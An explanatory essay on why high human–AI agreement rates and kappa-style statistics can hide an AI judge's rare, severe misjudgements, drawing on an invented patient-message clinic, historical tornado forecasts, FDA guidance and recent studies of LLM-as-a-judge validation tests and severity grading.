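# How a high human–AI agreement rate can hide rare, severe misjudgements

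## What an agreement rate measures and what it can hide

Before organisations let an AI system take over a judgement from people, such as which patient messages need an answer today or which chatbot replies break a rule, they usually have it judge items that people have also judged and compare the results. The share of items on which two raters give the same judgement is their *agreement rate*. Every item counts equally. If a nurse and an AI sort 200 messages into urgent and routine and put 180 of them in the same pile, their agreement rate is 90%, whichever 20 they disagree about.

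People disagree with each other too, so a 90% agreement rate could be excellent on one task and poor on another. Evaluators therefore often compare the AI's rate with *human–human agreement*, the agreement rate between human raters on the same task, and researchers have turned this comparison into formal tests for when an AI may replace a human rater. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a study of data analyses that reached opposing conclusions, includes such a comparison. Three human reviewers and an AI checked 40 of the analyses for major methodological errors, and the AI matched the majority of the reviewers on 28 of them, or 70%. The AI appears to pass the comparison, because it scored 0.52 against that majority on AC1, a coefficient that adjusts for chance agreement, while pairs of human reviewers averaged only 0.30 against each other.

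Two raters can agree and both be wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an existing one agree on 211 of 220 subjects. Both tests are wrong about seven of those 211, and six of the seven have the condition. To count errors rather than disagreements, an evaluator needs a *reference label* for each item, which is the judgement treated as correct and usually comes from an expert panel. FDA recommends that a panel create its standard independently of the new test's results, since otherwise those results would influence the standard used to judge the test.

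Reference labels also let us distinguish two kinds of error. A *severe case* is an item on which a wrong judgement could cause serious harm. A rater commits a *miss* by judging a severe case less serious than its reference label, and raises a *false alarm* by judging any item more serious than its label. The agreement rate adds together these two errors, which in a medical test with two outcomes are called false negatives and false positives.

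### An invented example: 10,000 patient messages

In an invented example, a clinic receives 10,000 messages from patients. An expert panel labels 100 of them as emergencies and the other 9,900 as routine. A second clinician and an AI then each sort all 10,000 without seeing the panel's labels.

| | Second clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught (of 100) | 95 | 60 |
| Misses | 5 | 40 |
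| False alarms | 595 | 360 |
| Routine messages left as routine | 9,305 | 9,540 |
| Agreement with the panel | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The panel and the clinician are all human, so the clinician's 94.0% is the human–human agreement rate on this task and the benchmark for the AI. The AI exceeds it by two percentage points but misses eight times as many emergencies. It makes 35 more misses than the clinician and 235 fewer false alarms, so it has 200 fewer disagreements in 10,000 cases, which is the two-point difference. The agreement rate doesn't show the extra misses because it counts a missed emergency and a false alarm equally.

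A rule that marks every message as routine scores even higher. It agrees with the panel on 9,900 messages, or 99.0%, but misses all 100 emergencies.

Meteorologists argued about this problem in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts of the central and eastern United States. He was right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published his results, G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes had occurred on 51 of the occasions. Finley had forecast 28 of them and missed 23, and he had raised 72 false alarms. His forecasts showed some skill, but on the measure he had chosen they scored lower than a constant forecast of "no tornado", which would have warned nobody.

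The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical tests, each compared with an existing method on 572 subjects. Both agree with the existing method on 552 subjects (96.5%). The first test detects 40 of the 59 subjects that the existing method classifies as positive (67.8%), with 19 misses and one false alarm. The second detects 40 of 41 (97.6%), with one miss and 19 false alarms. The FDA therefore discourages using an overall measure of agreement alone to describe how a test performs.

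### Correcting for chance

That measure is kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It is agreement corrected for what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement rate. Pe is the agreement rate expected if both raters assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

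For the AI in the example, Po is 0.96. It marks 420 messages as emergencies (60 correctly and 360 wrongly), which is 4.2% of the total, while the panel marks 1%. Both would mark the same message as an emergency by chance on 0.042 × 0.01 = 0.0004 of the messages, and as routine on 0.958 × 0.99 = 0.9484. So Pe is 0.9488, and kappa is 0.0112 / 0.0512, or about 0.22. The clinician marks 690 messages as emergencies, which gives a Pe of 0.9224 and a kappa of 0.0176 / 0.0776, or about 0.23.

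A rater who marks everything routine gets a kappa of exactly 0, because such a rater agrees with the panel no more often than chance predicts. Finley's tornado forecasts score higher on kappa than a constant forecast of "no tornado", which would also get 0. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, gives his forecasts a Heidke skill score of 36%, which for a two-way forecast is the same quantity as kappa.

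Kappa does not account for which kind of error is more dangerous. A missed emergency and a false alarm each lower Po by the same amount, one item in 10,000, and Pe depends only on how often each rater uses each label. With two labels, kappa stays the same if the numbers of misses and false alarms are swapped. FDA's two hypothetical tests both have a kappa of 0.78. In the message example, the clinician starts two points behind on raw agreement but loses slightly less to the correction for chance (a Pe of 0.9224 against the AI's 0.9488), because a rater who uses the "emergency" label more often would agree less often by chance with a panel that rarely uses it. These two effects happen to almost cancel, so the kappas are nearly tied at 0.23 and 0.22, and the 35 additional missed emergencies get no extra weight.

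*Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016) gives a starker pair of tests. One finds 70% of the people who have a condition and correctly clears 82% of those who do not; the other finds 99% and clears 68%. Both have a kappa of 0.45, though the first misses thirty times as many sick people as the second. Biswas, a statistician at FDA, also shows that when a condition is rare, kappa depends more on correctly clearing healthy people than on finding sick ones, because the healthy are the large majority. If one person in ten has the condition, a test that finds 90% of the sick and clears 80% of the healthy gets a kappa of 0.40. If the two percentages are swapped, the test misses twice as many sick people, but kappa rises to 0.53.

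A kappa as low as 0.22 might have ruled out the AI, but it would have ruled out the clinician too, and analysts have good reason to discount a low kappa when most items fall into one class. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%, but kappa is only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes got the same verdict. Rearranging the data so that the two verdicts are about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, raises kappa to 0.77. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials and reached 84% agreement on one feature, with a kappa of 0.04. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which sorts failures in conversations with AI systems into types, reports 94% agreement on one type, with a kappa of 0.32. When agreement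 is this high, a low kappa may mean that the raters disagree about the rare cases, or mainly that those cases are rare.

Zec and colleagues recommend AC1 instead, which *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* used. AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement in a way that never exceeds 0.5 when there are two labels, so lopsided data do not lower it as they lower kappa. AC1 may well be the better measure of how consistently people apply a label, but it is worse at revealing rare, severe misjudgements. On the 10,000 messages, it is about 0.94 for the clinician and 0.96 for the AI, so the AI again scores higher. Cohen (1968), *Weighted kappa*, lets some disagreements count more than others, but somebody has to choose the weights.

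### How low agreement on severe cases can go

Given only an agreement rate and the share of severe cases, it is possible to work out the worst that the rate allows. Write A for the overall agreement rate and s for the share of items that are severe. Write a for the agreement rate on the severe cases alone and b for the rate on all the others. The overall rate is the average of the two, with each counting in proportion to its share of the items:

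A = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Biswas uses the same identity to show how overall agreement shifts with the prevalence of a disease. Solved for a, it reads:

a = (A − (1 − s) × b) / s

For fixed A and s, a is lowest when b is highest, and b cannot exceed 1. Setting b to 1 means that the rater gets every ordinary item right and that all the disagreements fall on severe cases. The right-hand side then becomes (A − 1 + s) / s, which is 1 − (1 − A) / s. An agreement rate cannot be negative either, so agreement on severe cases can be as low as

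the larger of 0 and 1 − (1 − A) / s

The second expression is zero or less when s is at most 1 − A. In that range, the rater may have got every severe case wrong, because the rater disagrees with the reference labels at least as many times as there are severe cases.

Suppose A = 96%. If 1% of the items are severe, the formula gives 1 − 0.04 / 0.01 = −3, so the floor is 0. Among 10,000 messages there are 400 disagreements and only 100 emergencies, so the rater could misjudge every emergency. If 10% are severe, the formula gives 1 − 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.6. There are now 1,000 emergencies, and the rater can misjudge at most 400 of them, so at least 60% must be right. When emergencies make up 1% of messages, the agreement rate would have to be at least 99.95%, or at most five disagreements in 10,000, to guarantee on its own that a rater judges 95% of them correctly. The clinician in the example has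 600 disagreements in 10,000, so a bar set at that level of human–human agreement guarantees nothing about emergencies.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, the human majority passed 31 of the 40 analyses and found major errors in the other nine. The AI disagreed with that majority on 12, which gives an agreement rate of 70%. An AI reviewer could reach the same rate while passing all nine analyses the humans failed, if it also failed three that they passed. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published agreement and pass rates don't rule it out. The full table of verdicts would show whether it did.

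The floor describes the worst case. The invented AI catches 60 emergencies, well above the floor, because 360 of its 400 disagreements are false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) offers a small real example of how disagreements can gather on the serious items. A machine and a clinician each graded 20 clinical facts as critical, supporting or peripheral, and agreed on 85% when a grade one step away earned half credit. They disagreed about four of the seven facts that the machine had graded critical, but only two of the other 13. Most of the trouble was over-grading, since the clinician lowered all four of those facts and raised only one other fact to critical. Twenty facts are too few to show a general pattern, but they are reason enough not to assume, without checking, that disagreements are spread evenly.

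### Rarity and unequal cost

The agreement rate is misleading in the message example because emergencies are rare and missing one is much worse than raising a false alarm. It would be less misleading if only one of these were true.

When all mistakes are equally serious, the agreement rate ranks sorters correctly even if some kinds of message are rare. Suppose the 100 special messages were questions about parking, and a misfiled message wasted a minute of somebody's time whichever way the mistake went. The clinician's 600 disagreements would then waste 600 minutes and the AI's 400 would waste 400, so the AI would be the better sorter, as the agreement rate indicates. The rule that never finds a parking question would deserve its 99.0% too, because its lack of skill would waste only 100 minutes of the clinic's time.

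If half of the 10,000 messages were emergencies, missing one would still be worse than raising a false alarm, but emergencies would no longer be rare. For a rater with 96% overall agreement, the lowest possible agreement on emergencies would rise to 1 − 0.04 / 0.5, or 92%. Suppose the two raters perform as before: the clinician catches 95% of emergencies and clears 94.0% of routine messages, while the AI catches 60% and clears 96.4%. The clinician would now agree with the panel on 94.5% of messages and the AI on 78.2%. This 16-point gap would make the AI's worse performance visible from the overall agreement rate alone. The clinician has the higher agreement rate when more than about 6.4% of messages are emergencies; below that share, the AI does.

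The FDA illustrates the same dependence with an example of 220 subjects. The new test agrees with the existing one on 95.9% of them overall and on 90.9% of those the existing test calls positive. If there were four times as many healthy subjects and neither test changed, overall agreement would rise to 97.5%, while agreement on the positives would fall to 76.8%. A hospital that tried out an AI on a ward of very sick patients and then used it on the general public could see its agreement rate improve simply because more of the people were healthy.

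When emergencies are common, a high agreement rate can no longer hide an AI that misses most of them, but the AI can still miss many. If it catches at least 92% of 5,000 emergencies, it can miss as many as 400, which is more than the total number of emergencies in the original example. People also don't always agree on which kind of error is worse, even though the patient messages make it look obvious. According to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service, General William B. Hazen ordered an end to tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. Anyone who shares that belief should prefer the forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

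## Checking an AI against human–human agreement

Organisations often want an AI to judge questions that have no correct answer to check against, such as which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. Human–human agreement therefore became the standard for evaluating an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or classifies outputs in place of a human reviewer. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), numerous studies treat such a model as another annotator.

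Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known early result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote a set of 80 two-part questions called MT-Bench, collected answers from six chatbots, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

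Both rates exclude ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it reversed when the two answers swapped places. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on the first part of each question, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the second part, the rates were 66% and 67%. Excluding ties cut the number of human–human comparisons on the first part by a third, from 721 to 479, and presumably removed the closest ones.

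Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer AI judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench the judges matched the human verdict on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement explains only a small part of this gap of 34 to 41 points, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. Two judges choosing at random among "A", "B" and "tie" would agree a third of the time. Correcting 85% for that gives a kappa of 0.78, well above the 0.48 they report alongside it.

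Ties probably explain the rest, because the raw rate excludes comparisons that people called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. The 66% rate from 2023, which includes ties, becomes 0.49 when corrected for chance, and the human–human rates of 63% and 67% become about 0.45 and 0.5. A kappa of 0.48 is roughly what two people achieve on this task, although it looks poor on its own.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

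Comparing two percentages leaves open how many items to check and how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a procedure with a yes-or-no result, which they call the alt-test. It needs at least three people who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The steps are:

1. Set one person aside. For every item, work out what share of the remaining people gave the same label as the AI, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside.
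2. Find the fraction of items on which the AI's share is at least as high as the person's. This is the AI's *advantage probability* over that person. Then find the fraction on which the person did at least as well as the AI. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, written ε (epsilon), from the person's fraction, because AI labels are cheaper. The AI beats that person if its own fraction is higher than the result by a statistically significant margin.
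4. Repeat with each person set aside in turn. The share of people whom the AI beats is its *winning rate*, and the AI passes if this is at least 0.5.

With three people, the AI has to beat two of them. Calderon and colleagues compare AI judges by averaging the advantage probabilities over all the people, because a winning rate based on three people can take only four values.

The study tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. No model passed on MT-Bench, the source of the 2023 claim, where every model had a winning rate of zero with the basic prompt.

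The recommended ε is 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. At 0.2, an AI can trail an expert by nearly 20 percentage points and still pass, given enough items. The reasoning is that experts' time is expensive, so replacing them is worth some loss of quality. But organisations often pay for experts because mistakes matter, so the allowance may be largest where a misjudgement would do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues say that the choice of ε can also reflect the consequences of mistakes, and that high-stakes uses can demand a higher winning rate, but their default values depend on the annotators' expertise and reliability.

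The alt-test also counts every item equally. When only one trusted expert is available, a version of the test compares the AI with a less expert person, using the expert's labels as the standard. The invented clinic could run this version with its panel as the expert and the second clinician as the less expert person. The AI's overall agreement with the panel is two points higher than the clinician's, so the AI would pass even with no allowance, despite missing 40 emergencies.

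A similar problem appeared in SummEval, a real dataset of machine-written summaries that experts scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. People gave a 5 for consistency in 89% of cases, and only one of the models, a small one from Mistral, also gave mostly 5s. Its scores barely correlated with people's across the whole dataset (0.12), yet it passed on consistency with an advantage probability of 0.87, while the other models were at around 0.45. It came close to the rule that marks every message as routine. Calderon and colleagues suggest correcting for this by giving more weight to items with rare labels. That would help the clinic, whose emergencies are rare, but it would give the same extra weight to rare questions about parking.

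### What the AltRA-Test changes

The alt-test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out a lot of crowdsourced data. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human labels for each item, usually three, and replaces one of them with the AI's label. It then compares agreement within this mixed panel with agreement within the all-human panel, and repeats the comparison many times on resampled items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for any number of raters. The AI passes if the mixed panel agrees as well as the all-human panel, within a margin.

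The change to the margin matters more here. By default, replacing a person with the AI may increase the panel's disagreement by at most 10%, so the AI has almost no room to differ from people where they nearly always agree. The alt-test's allowance stays at 0.2 however closely the experts agree.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best prompt for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. They found that about 100 items are often enough for the test. They also warn that an AI can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and suggest testing each group separately when its views matter. The margin still applies to an average over all items, so disagreement about ordinary messages can let an AI pass despite errors on emergencies.

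### Validation in safety evaluations

According to Calderon and colleagues, many studies that use AI labels never measure how well those labels match people's, and the rest typically report a traditional measure such as an agreement rate, kappa or a correlation. Safety evaluations also report these measures. EUDAIMONIA reports 86.7% agreement between AI and humans, against 88.9% between humans. MHSafeEval reports agreement of 77.9% to 86.8%, with kappas of only 0.33 to 0.39. These figures are a useful first check, but they don't show how many severe items the comparison contained or how many of those the AI got right.

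A model can pass validation on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. In one of Calderon and colleagues' ten datasets, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people, across 880 items. GPT-4o passed on the dataset as a whole, with a winning rate of 0.75. When the researchers tested the ten aspects of support separately, every model failed on four of them. The aspects that models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

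In another dataset, six trained annotators scored melanoma-related features in images of skin lesions, with 500 items in total. The models passed the test on colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. These breakdowns are by topic, so even they don't show how the models did on the most distressed teenagers or the cancerous lesions.

### Where the disagreements fall

An AI can agree with people as often as they agree with each other, even if people disagree mainly about borderline items and the AI disagrees with them about items they all find clear. Suppose three clinicians sort the same 300 messages. They all agree on 270 and split two to one on the other 30, with each clinician in the minority ten times. Each pair of clinicians then agrees on 280 messages, or 93.3%. Two AIs then sort the same messages.

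| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Split messages on which it sides with the majority (of 30) | 30 | 0 |
| Unanimous messages on which it contradicts all three clinicians (of 270) | 10 | 0 |
| Average agreement with a clinician | 93.3% | 93.3% |

When the three clinicians split on a message, only one of the three pairs agrees. AI A sides with the majority, so its agreement rate on that message is 2/3, compared with 1/3 among the clinicians. Three split messages therefore offset one on which it contradicts all three clinicians. If its ten contradictions are all missed emergencies, it has missed ten that every clinician caught. AI B sides with the minority on every split but never contradicts a unanimous verdict. Both AIs match human–human agreement exactly, and both would pass the alt-test at any of the recommended allowances.

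The most direct evidence on which of them real AI judges resemble comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers took 14 published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and had 13 language models classify them. They also classified the texts themselves, using the same written instructions and without discussing difficult cases.

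AI–human agreement was higher in the studies where the researchers agreed more with each other. In the seven studies where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the researchers' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

Nakamura and colleagues then set each person aside in turn and checked whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable studies, the models matched the person set aside on 89% of texts where the other two agreed, and on 66% where they disagreed. In the less reliable studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other much more about the texts that divided people.

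Subject experts also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models. For two of the studies, five experts classified 20 texts each. Half were texts on which the models agreed most, and half were texts on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement between an AI and a person should not automatically count as the AI's error.

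That puts real models between AI A and AI B, but closer to AI B. In the more reliable studies, the models disagreed with the person set aside on 11% of the texts on which the other two people agreed. The published agreement rates imply that the person set aside disagreed with the pair on about 8% of these texts. The 11% includes some texts on which the model sided with the pair against the person set aside. Removing those suggests, very roughly, that the models contradicted all three people on 6% of the texts on which all three agreed. In the less reliable studies, the models and the person set aside each disagreed with an agreeing pair about 19% of the time.

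These are averages over 13 models, several of them small, and the best current ones may do better. The texts were about subjects such as taxes and gun control, so we can't tell from them whether an AI's departures from unanimous judgements fall on severe cases. In 10,000 patient messages, a rate of 6% would mean 600 errors. That would be tolerable if the errors were spread evenly, since they would affect about six of the 100 emergencies, but they could also include all 100.

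AI judges that agree with people at similar rates can still differ widely on questions with a settled answer. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B matched human verdicts on MT-Bench 85% and 84% of the time. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on objective correctness, the same models scored 96% and 66%. This suggests that the MT-Bench figures reveal little about clear-cut errors. However, JudgeBench uses different items, many of them harder, so its scores don't directly measure how often either model contradicts unanimous people.

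Zheng and colleagues had already found an example in 2023, using the same GPT-4 judge that matched people 85% of the time. They gave it pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. In at least one case it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. Giving it a reference answer cut the failures to three.

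Human–human agreement also depends on the instructions people receive. For one of the 14 studies, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules to define the categories more clearly, and alpha among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small ones did worse. An organisation that gives its reviewers vague rules will therefore measure low human–human agreement and hold its AI to a low standard. It would do better to clarify the rules before measuring human–human and human–AI agreement.

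### Running the same tests on severe cases alone

These tests don't require evaluators to mix severe and ordinary items. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately when an AI will work in several, and an evaluator could treat severe cases as a domain. In the clinic, this would reveal the AI's failure. On the 100 emergencies alone, it trails the second clinician by 35 points, so it fails even with the expert allowance of 0.2.

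I think this reply is correct, but it requires much more than the 50 to 100 random items that the original test needs. Somebody has to decide which cases are severe without looking at the AI's answers. The standard version of the alt-test then requires at least 30 severe cases, preferably 50 to 100, each labelled by three qualified people. At the clinic, a random sample of 100 messages would contain one emergency on average.

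The allowance, ε, also has to shrink. If an improved AI caught 85 of the 100 emergencies and the clinician still caught 95, the AI would miss three times as many as the clinician but still pass at an ε of 0.2.

A set of severe cases also can't reveal false alarms. An AI that marked every message as an emergency would get a perfect score on it, so the evaluator needs a separate result for ordinary messages. The AltRA-Test needs a further change. Omar and colleagues recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, but alpha, like kappa, can be close to zero even among careful clinicians when nearly every label is the same. The test allows other measures of agreement, and the raw rate would be a reasonable choice here.

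An evaluator who has already run the alt-test can do an easier check. The data include every person's label for every item, so the evaluator can list the items that all the people labelled the same way but the AI labelled differently, and have an expert read them. The list would contain ten messages for AI A and none for AI B. It would miss some emergencies, because clinicians also disagree about ambiguous cases, and a patient whose symptoms split the clinicians two to one may still need an answer today.

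## Deciding which cases are severe

An evaluator has to identify the severe cases before scoring them on their own. At the invented clinic, the panel did this when it labelled 100 messages as emergencies. On most tasks, the reference labels give the right answers but don't show how much a wrong answer would matter, so somebody has to grade severity separately.

### Severe cases and severe errors

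The severity of a case is the worst harm that a wrong judgement about it could cause. The severity of an error is the harm that one particular wrong judgement would cause.

Not every error on a severe case is a severe error. Suppose the AI gives each message a topic and a priority, and a patient writes to the clinic that she has had crushing chest pain since breakfast. Marking her message as routine would be a severe error, because nobody might read it until the next day and she could die. Filing it under "digestion" would be a minor error if the AI still marked it as an emergency, because a clinician would open it within minutes.

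Evaluators need case severity to group the cases before testing, and error severity to estimate how much harm the AI's mistakes would do. With only two labels, each case allows only one mistake, so the two kinds of severity are nearly the same. They differ more when a task has several labels, as medical triage does, or when the AI writes free text.

In free text, even errors of the same type can differ greatly in severity. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI that helps assess a patient's risks before surgery. Leaving an old course of antibiotics out of the patient's history would usually do no harm. Leaving out bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, could be fatal, because the high oxygen levels routinely used under anaesthetic can scar the lungs of someone who took it years ago. An evaluator who graded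 errors by type would give both omissions the same grade, because each is a missing drug.

### Grading before seeing the AI's answers

The clinic's AI missed 40 of the 100 emergencies. If a reviewer read those 40 messages afterwards and decided that 20 were not emergencies, the AI's record would improve from 60 out of 100 to 60 out of 80, although it had caught nothing more. The reviewer might be right about some of the 20, but some of the 60 messages that the AI caught might be doubtful too, and nobody would have checked those as closely.

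In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, a physician graded 24 facts from medical consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral without seeing a model's grades. The model had graded ten of these facts critical and reported them missing from the notes. The physician graded one of these ten critical. Later that day, the physician reconsidered all the facts they had disagreed on, with the model's grades and reasons in view, and the number rose to six.

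The physician had graded all 24 facts in under eight minutes, so the model's reasons may well have supplied context that the physician missed in a quick reading. One fact, a cough, looked minor until the physician considered it alongside signs in the patient's calf that suggested a blood clot. But the second look covered only the disagreements, so it could raise agreement with the model but not lower it.

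Evaluators should also settle the wording of their standard in advance. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes written by three commercial AI scribes, products that draft clinical notes from consultations. They gave a reviewing model 1,295 possible errors and told it to reject any it defensibly could. It upheld 9.3% of them. When they replaced this strict instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else, it upheld 79.0%. The share of sampled notes found to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. These figures concern whether something counts as an error, not how severe it is. But severity grades also depend on a written standard, so an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the AI's mistakes can greatly influence the result.

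An evaluator can grade the severity of an error only after the AI has made it, but can write the grading rules beforehand and mix the AI's errors with people's so that the graders don't know whose they are grading. Another option is to plant errors of known severity and see whether the AI finds them.

### Rating severity on a written scale

The most direct way to grade severity is for experts to rate each item on a written scale. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* prints its scale in full. Graders work through four steps:

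1. If a competent clinician might act differently because of the error, it is critical.
2. If the error removes a safeguard or creates a risk for later, such as an unrecorded allergy, it is also critical.
3. If it only makes the note a noticeably worse record, it is supporting.
4. Any other error is peripheral.

Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one. They are supposed to grade the consequence of the error, "not the drama of the topic". A missing drug allergy is critical even if it sounds dull, while a vividly described symptom that went away by itself may be peripheral.

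A written scale appears to make grades much more consistent. Without one, two models agreed on 66% of 171 items, but their kappa was only 0.18. One of them graded 52 items as supporting, and the other graded 37 of those as critical. With the scale, two models reached a kappa of 0.66. That comparison overstates the scale's effect because the graders and items also changed. The models without the scale were successive versions from one company, while those with it came from different companies and graded 683 items. On the original, harder matching task, kappa with the scale was 0.50 to 0.56, so much of the improvement probably comes from the scale.

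Two graders can apply a scale in the same way and both be too strict. One model graded 51% of a set of items as critical without the scale and 64% with it. In a separate check of 20 facts, the study's lead author, a physician, kept only three of the models' seven "critical" grades. The lead author also designed the grading and works for Composo, which builds AI evaluation tools.

Later checks on errors from the scribe audit didn't show that the models were consistently too harsh or too lenient. The same physician graded four of 20 errors more severely than the models had, and none less severely. An independent clinician graded 12 other errors and rated three of them less severe than the models had. Across both sets, 25 of 32 grades matched exactly, and the rest were one grade apart. That is good agreement for most purposes, but a one-grade difference can move an error into or out of the severe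 group.

### Using rules from guidelines

The clinic could instead write rules based on medical guidelines, such as "treat any message that mentions chest pain as an emergency". Rules are easy to apply to all 10,000 messages and give the same result every time. However, they cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw, and they usually depend on what a message mentions. The chest pain rule would include a message from a patient whose pain has gone, and leave out one from a patient who says her arm feels heavy and she can't stop sweating.

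The anaesthetist who advised Clegg and colleagues remembered a rule of this kind for bleomycin, under which staff put a warning sticker on the front of the patient's notes. The rule worked for a danger they already knew about, provided somebody had applied the sticker.

*SynCED-EnDe 2025* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2025) presents a dataset for testing whether AI can detect dangerous mistranslations from English to German, and it combines rules with ratings. Software tagged sentences that contained names, numbers, negations or safety-related words, since mistranslating these is more likely to matter. But a wrong number could be the dose of a medicine or the length of a film, so OpenAI's GPT-4o also rated severity from 1 to 5 for the 1,000 sentence pairs in the test set.

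GPT-4o rated how easy each error was to spot on a separate scale. That is worth copying, because a glaring mistake can easily seem more serious than it is. In this dataset, obviousness was largely unrelated to severity. Two other choices are less useful for finding severe cases. Chopra and colleagues told the model to avoid 1s and 5s unless they were clearly justified, although 5 was the grade for a critical error. They also combined severity (S) with how far the translation departed from the original meaning (A):

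Risk = 0.6 × S + 0.4 × A

A translation rated 5 for severity and only 2 for change in meaning gets a risk score of 3.8, as does one rated 3 for severity and 5 for change in meaning. An evaluator who chose test cases by risk score would treat the two alike, so it is better to keep the severity rating separate.

### Tracing the effect on a decision

Evaluators can sometimes work out what an error would have changed. Researchers who write a systematic review try to find every study on a question and combine the results, often by calculating a weighted average. AI can help them find the relevant publications, which may be scattered among thousands. Evaluators usually judge such a system by its recall, the share of relevant publications it finds, which counts every relevant publication equally.

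Kusa and Knoth (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, propose measuring how much a review's results would change without the publications that the system missed. In their hypothetical review of five studies, A to E, an event is 2.65 times as common in the treated group as in the control group, and study A carries 63% of the weight. A system that found only one of the studies would have a recall of 20%, whichever study it was. The ratio would be almost unchanged, at 2.63, if that study were A, but it would fall to 0.52 if it were E. The event would then appear less common in the treated group, although the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 8.53.

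They also ran a simulation on 824 results from 32 real reviews by Cochrane, the largest producer of medical reviews. Removing one random publication from each review changed 38 results (4.6%), and removing five changed 200 (24%). These counts include any change larger than a rounding error, so many of the changes may have been trivial. Removing one publication reversed or eliminated only about nine results, mostly because there were no studies left to calculate them from.

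Half of the results depended on only one or two studies. A small trial can therefore be a severe case if it is the only one on its question, while a larger trial may be dispensable if several others found the same thing. A grader who reads one publication at a time can't judge severity, because it depends on which other studies the review includes. When Kusa and Knoth ranked systems by how much they distorted the results, only the best system kept the rank it had on a standard measure.

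Kusa and Knoth point out that nobody knows these effects until a review is finished. The method therefore can't be used for new reviews, but it can still be used for a test set, because an evaluator can take finished reviews and grade every publication before running the AI.

A bigger problem is that most decisions can't be rerun the way an average can be recalculated without one study. The clinic could look up what happened to the patient with chest pain, but if a clinician sent an ambulance in time, she may have recovered completely, and the clinic still wouldn't know what would have happened if it had missed her message. The panel would have to estimate that, which is expert rating again. The practical approach for the clinic is to use rules to find likely emergencies, have experts rate those and a random sample of the remaining messages, and check patient records for dangers the experts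 overlooked.

### Testing AI judges on graded omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* avoided grading errors after the fact by planting them in clinical notes. Its test set contains 500 pairs of notes, each an accurate note and a copy with one error. The copy omits a fact from the consultation in 298 pairs and adds or alters something in the other 202. Two models graded how serious each omission was. AI judges then read the consultation transcript and assessed the notes.

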